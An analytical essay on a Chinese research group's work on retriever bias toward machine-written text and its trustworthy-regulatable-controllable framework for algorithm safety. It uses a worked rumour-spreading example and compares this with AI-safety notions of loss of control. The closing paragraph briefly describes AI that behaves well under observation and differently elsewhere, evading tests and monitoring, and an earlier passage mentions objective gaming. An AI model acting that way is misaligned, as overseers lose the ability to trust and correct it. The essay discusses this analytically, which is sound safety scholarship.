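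In text search, the usual explanation for the bias toward machine-written text was perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. Machine-written text tends to have low perplexity, and *Perplexity Trap* argued that search models overrate such text. Xion and Nejdl (2026) disagreed in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*. They measured perplexity with the search models' own internal representations and found that it matched relevance little better than chance. They also showed that training can introduce the bias. The search model Contriever favoured human text on both of their datasets, but a version trained on MS MARCO, a large collection of search queries with relevant passages marked, favoured machine-written text on both.

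The group reached a similar conclusion two months later. Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, tested 13 search models on 14 datasets. The five models trained mainly on relevance favoured machine-written text in all 70 model-dataset combinations, although nine of the differences were not statistically significant. The other eight models gave mixed results. When the researchers trained three of those eight on MS MARCO, all three shifted towards machine-written text.

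They attribute the bias to the training data. The passages marked as relevant in MS MARCO tend to be more predictable than the others and to use slightly rarer words, and machine-written passages differ from human ones in the same two ways. A search model that learns to use these differences as a shortcut for judging relevance will then favour machine-written text. Perplexity plays only a small part in this account, since its correlation with the models' scores was between −0.021 and −0.033. Other features of the text must matter more, so Xion and Nejdl's objection may still hold. The findings cover only text, and the bias in image search may have a different cause.

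This work continues the group's earlier research. Huang and colleagues, including MatchPyramid co-authors Guo Jiafeng and Cheng, still study how a program learns relevance. MatchPyramid learned to give technical terms extra weight, which helped it match scientific abstracts, but a similar tendency can favour machine-written passages for reasons unrelated to the query. Pang Liang, Xu Jun and Cheng, who worked together on MatchPyramid, also co-wrote the image study, so their collaboration outlasted Xu Jun's move to Renmin University.

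The network research has no comparable successor among these studies. The closest is the work on the vicious circle in image search, where showing generated pictures leads to more of them, much as each repost in the group's 2015 model made further reposts more likely. But Xu Shicheng and colleagues did not model the circle as a spreading process, although Shen was one of them. None of the studies uses repost chains, follower networks or the group's methods for predicting popularity. Other papers by the group may do so, but the only link between these experiments and the network research is that Shen, Cao and Liu worked on both.

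## Trustworthy, regulatable, controllable: the group's definition of algorithm safety

The experiments on language models each examine one kind of program, but the harm a program does can also depend on who uses it and what other programs do. In 2025 Cheng Xueqi and five co-authors proposed a wider subject, intelligent algorithm safety, which covers all of this. Their paper, "Intelligent algorithm safety: Concepts, scientific problems and prospects", appeared in the *Bulletin of Chinese Academy of Sciences* among several articles on AI and public security. It sets three goals, which they call the TRC paradigm: trustworthiness, regulatability and controllability.

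The paper proposes research rather than reporting results, and it is also part of a policy debate. The journal's editors introduced the series of articles by citing a Communist Party decision that called for a system of AI safety supervision. Li Guojie, a former director of ICT who co-wrote the paper, guided the planning of the series and wrote its preface, *Challenges on Public Security System in AI Era*, with two colleagues (Cao, Sheng and Li, 2025). Shan Shiguang also co-wrote the paper, which helps to explain why his team at ICT has almost the same three goals.

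### Three levels of risk

Cheng and his co-authors define intelligent algorithms as the methods within computational processes that realise intelligence. These methods often depend on data, involve uncertain calculations and reach conclusions that people cannot explain. For example, a recommender, the program that chooses which posts a user sees, learns from past clicks and works with probabilities, and its makers may be unable to explain why it chose a particular post. An ordinary sorting program has none of these features, and a programmer can prove that it will put any list in order.

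According to the paper, the risks widen as people and machines become more closely integrated. Each level has its own goal and its own scientific question:

| Level | Goal | Scientific question |
|---|---|---|
| The algorithm alone | Trustworthiness of its internal decisions | How to determine the "trust region" of an uncertain algorithm |
| An algorithm serving people | Regulatability of the service | How to monitor a black-box model transparently |
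| A whole system of people and machines | Controllability of system-wide risk | How to sense a critical point |

A trust region can be thought of as the set of situations in which an algorithm is reliable enough to use. One simple way to write it is:

R = {x : P(the algorithm is wrong on x) ≤ δ}

Here *x* is a situation and δ is the highest acceptable chance of error, for example 1%. But developers can estimate the chance of error only for situations similar to those they have tested. A driving program with a good record on dry roads may still fail in snow, and its developers need to know this before anyone uses it in snow.

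The second question concerns models whose workings are hidden or too complicated to follow. Outsiders can still test these models, which can reveal a harmful pattern without explaining its cause. The paper cites a 2021 audit of YouTube in which researchers ran automated accounts that watched videos promoting misinformation and then videos debunking it, and recorded how the recommendations changed.

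The paper places seven research directions and four recommendations within a framework of "measurement-evaluation-enhancement", in which researchers measure a property, judge whether the result is good enough, and improve the algorithm if it is not. For example, a project by Beihang University's DIG laboratory, which is separate from Cheng's group, includes plans for quality standards for algorithms, tools that trace their decisions to locate faults, and changes to the models' structure. Its demonstrations are in image classification, sentiment analysis and speech recognition, where a test can examine one model at a time.

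Each step depends on the measurement, and the group's study of model editing had found that an unrealistic test could make an unreliable method look almost perfect. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Resilience*, similarly complain that evaluations lack real scenarios. They propose a different set of aims, which includes recovery after failure. The TRC goals do not name recovery, although managing risk across a whole system would presumably require it.

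### What the group had already proposed in 2020

Five years earlier, Cheng, Shen Huawei and Li had co-written another programme for the same journal. In *Data Science and Computing Intelligence*, Cheng, Mei and colleagues (2020) drew on a scientific meeting to list seven problems for the field. They argued that larger datasets were bringing smaller gains and that AI needed a better theory. The table compares the seven problems with the later paper.

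| Problem in 2020 | What the authors wanted to know | Closest idea in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation and causation | When a correlation is a safe guide to a decision | Trustworthiness |
| Complexity | How much data and how complex a model a task needs | Trust regions |
| Unlimited data, limited resources | How to train a self-driving car that cannot practise on every road | Trust regions |
| New forms of intelligence | How to combine human and machine thinking in uncertain, complex systems | Human-machine systems |
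| Tests of general intelligence | What could replace the Turing test and give repeatable results | Measurement and evaluation |
| Common measures for data | How to compare data from different fields | Measurement, but of data |
| Trusted data sharing | How to share data without exposing private information | No close equivalent |

The 2020 authors were therefore already interested in uncertainty. They even asked for a theory that would guarantee upper and lower bounds on a model's abilities, which is close to asking where people can trust it. They also described the world's connected people, machines and physical objects as a single complex system that keeps changing.

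The role of people in that system changed. In 2020 the authors wanted a "human in the loop" mainly to make up for the weaknesses of machines. Their medical example combined a doctor's judgement with a program's because AI was not reliable enough to replace the doctor. In 2025 the combination of people and machines is itself a source of risk. None of the seven earlier problems concerns the harm an algorithm might do to society, although the last includes privacy.

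The treatment of rumours changed in the same way. The 2020 paper proposed using data analysis to separate true from false claims, to judge and guide public opinion, and to trace rumours during the Covid-19 pandemic. Algorithms were then a tool against rumours, but under the 2025 definition they may also be part of the reason rumours spread.

### A recommender that spreads a rumour

Suppose someone posts a false report that a city's tap water is poisoned. A recommender shows each copy of the post to 24 people, and 4% of them repost it. Each copy therefore produces 0.96 new copies on average, so the rumour eventually dies out. The expected total, including the original, is 1/(1 − 0.96), or 25 copies.

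Engineers then improve the recommender so that it finds 26 interested people for each copy instead of 24. If 4% still repost it, each copy now produces 1.04 others, which moves the system past a critical point. Most such rumours would still die out by chance, but about 8% would keep growing until they ran short of new readers.

No part of the system has broken. The program correctly predicts who will repost, the engineers can inspect its records, and the users are passing on what they believe to be a warning. In *面向可信的群体智能与 AI智能体* (on trustworthy swarm intelligence and AI agents), Yan, Xie and colleagues describe how simple local interactions can produce complex behaviour in a whole group, and note that such a group can keep working when some members fail. In the case of the rumour, the group fails even though all its members are working.

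This is a good argument for a third level. Several other Chinese schemes have only two. TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, divides risks in its *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* into those of the technology and those of its application. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025) criticise existing risk classifications as fragmented and make a similar division for language models in *面向安全治理的大语言模型风险分析与应对策略研究*. Either scheme could list the rumour as an application risk, but the TRC paradigm also directs attention to the interaction that caused it.

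The group's 2015 model of reposting offers a way to make the third question precise. In the model, each repost directly causes α/β others on average, and the critical value of that ratio is also one. A platform could look for warning signs as the ratio rises. At a ratio of 0.8, the tenth round of reposts would on average be 11% of the size of the original. At 0.96 it would be 66%, so rumours would take noticeably longer to fade. But real users differ, and a shocking message may push the ratio past one before anyone has enough data to estimate it.

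Controllability has another limit that better measurement would not remove. It lets people stop a message but does not establish whether they should, since a true warning can spread just as a false one does.

### Whether the levels can be separated

The obvious repair is to change the recommender so that it reaches fewer people, which alters the algorithm at the first level even though the problem is at the third. The diagnosis also depends on how one describes the recommender's task. The recommender succeeded if its task was to predict reposts, but it was untrustworthy from the start if its task was to show people useful information.

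Other writers divide the same terms differently. According to *An Overview of Trust Standards for Communication Networks and Future Digital World* (2022), a technical report from the standards bodies ISO and IEC treats controllability as one way to establish trust. In *How is "Trust" Between Humans and Machines Possible?*, Wang Liang and Liu Yufei argue that what people call trust in AI is really reliance on its performance, and that it needs meaningful human control, with the system responding to human reasons and a clear line of responsibility back to people. In both accounts, control belongs to the level where Cheng and his co-authors put trustworthiness.

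The legal scholar Huang Weiwen goes further in *算法信任的法律性质* (on the legal nature of trust in algorithms), arguing that the law protects a relationship between the provider and the user, rather than the user's feeling of trust or the algorithm's trustworthiness. A bank employee interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) gave a practical example. The bank's model makes suggestions and a person approves them, so trust depends partly on the bank keeping its promise to have a person there, which testing the model alone could not confirm.

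None of these works is a direct criticism of the TRC paper. Its authors could reasonably reply that they do not need the levels to be independent, since they call the paradigm hierarchical and describe safety as extending from one level to the next. They could also answer Huang that an algorithm's trustworthiness is still worth measuring, even if the law protects something else. But if the levels depend on one another, a developer cannot certify an algorithm as trustworthy once and then put it to any use, because a new use may expose it to situations outside its trust region.

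### Who does the regulating

The term "regulatability" does not specify who regulates the algorithm. The Chinese wording in the preface to the series is 可信、可管、可控, and 管 can mean either managing or supervising. The regulator could therefore be a company managing its own recommender or a government supervising that company. The difference matters because a company may have a commercial reason to leave the rumour alone.

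The preface gives the state a large role. For AI-generated content, Cao, Sheng and Li propose that models add a visible label and a hidden watermark identifying the model and the user, that platforms detect unlabelled content as it spreads, and that investigators trace harmful material to its source. They want regulators, research institutions and companies to work together. They acknowledge that criminals can remove the traces by rewording or compressing the content, and that detectors will also flag harmless AI-generated material. These measures would not help with false reports written by people, such as one about tap water.

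Opaque algorithms make it hard for regulators to notice risks in time, and the algorithms change faster than the rules, as Deng points out in *Governing Algorithmic Chaos in Innovation and Regulation*. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (2026), a government research institute, reports that safety evaluation is becoming harder and that traditional management fits AI poorly. These problems are practical reasons to study transparent monitoring, though monitoring will achieve little unless somebody has the authority to act on the findings.

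Weng Chunlu (2025) of the Central Party School makes a more general criticism in *从二阶防控到四阶规避* (on safety baselines for AI), arguing that research on AI risk has concentrated on processes and results and neglected the people or organisations the risk comes from. This objection applies to the TRC levels because they sort risks by how many people and machines are involved, not by who is responsible. In the rumour example, responsibility could fall on the first poster, the engineers, the company or the users who reposted. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, interviewed by the *People's Daily* overseas edition in July 2026, warned of the same problem when AI makes important decisions, and called for people to remain in the loop.

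In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the American computer scientist Ben Shneiderman assigns the work more clearly: technical practices make a system reliable, managers create a culture of safety, and independent bodies provide oversight that supports trust. The TRC paper cites a later article on independent safety audits that Shneiderman co-wrote, so its authors knew of this approach. They say they hope for "human-machine co-governance", which leaves open how independent the human overseers would be. Their independence matters for a recommender because a platform that removes any post on official request, even a true one, is highly regulatable.

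### Control of a system and control of an AI

In English-language research on AI safety, "loss of control" usually has a narrower meaning. The TRC paper cites *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), in which Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao and others warn that people could irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems. The danger there comes from an AI that pursues unwanted goals and can resist correction. The recommender cannot resist correction. Its operators can switch it off at any time, although people may keep repeating the rumour.

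Some Chinese researchers also use the narrower meaning. *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) identifies as one source of danger that an AI's autonomous consciousness could be uncontrollable, and proposes assessing an AI's abilities, motives and behaviour and giving it human values. Cheng and his co-authors instead define controllability as managing risk across a whole system, which would include a rumour or a market crash in which no program had a motive.

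Alignment, the effort to make an AI's goals match what people intend, fits mostly at the first level of their scheme. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which the paper also cites, discusses programs that score well on a stated objective in ways their designers did not want. On that view, the recommender went wrong because its objective was reposts rather than useful information. Correcting the objective would help but would not determine how a million users and several competing platforms behave together.

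The wider definition is weak on AI that behaves well under observation and differently elsewhere, which is the case the narrower definition handles best. Tests might place such a system inside its trust region, and monitoring might detect nothing unusual. The first visible sign could then come at the third level, after the system had passed its critical point.
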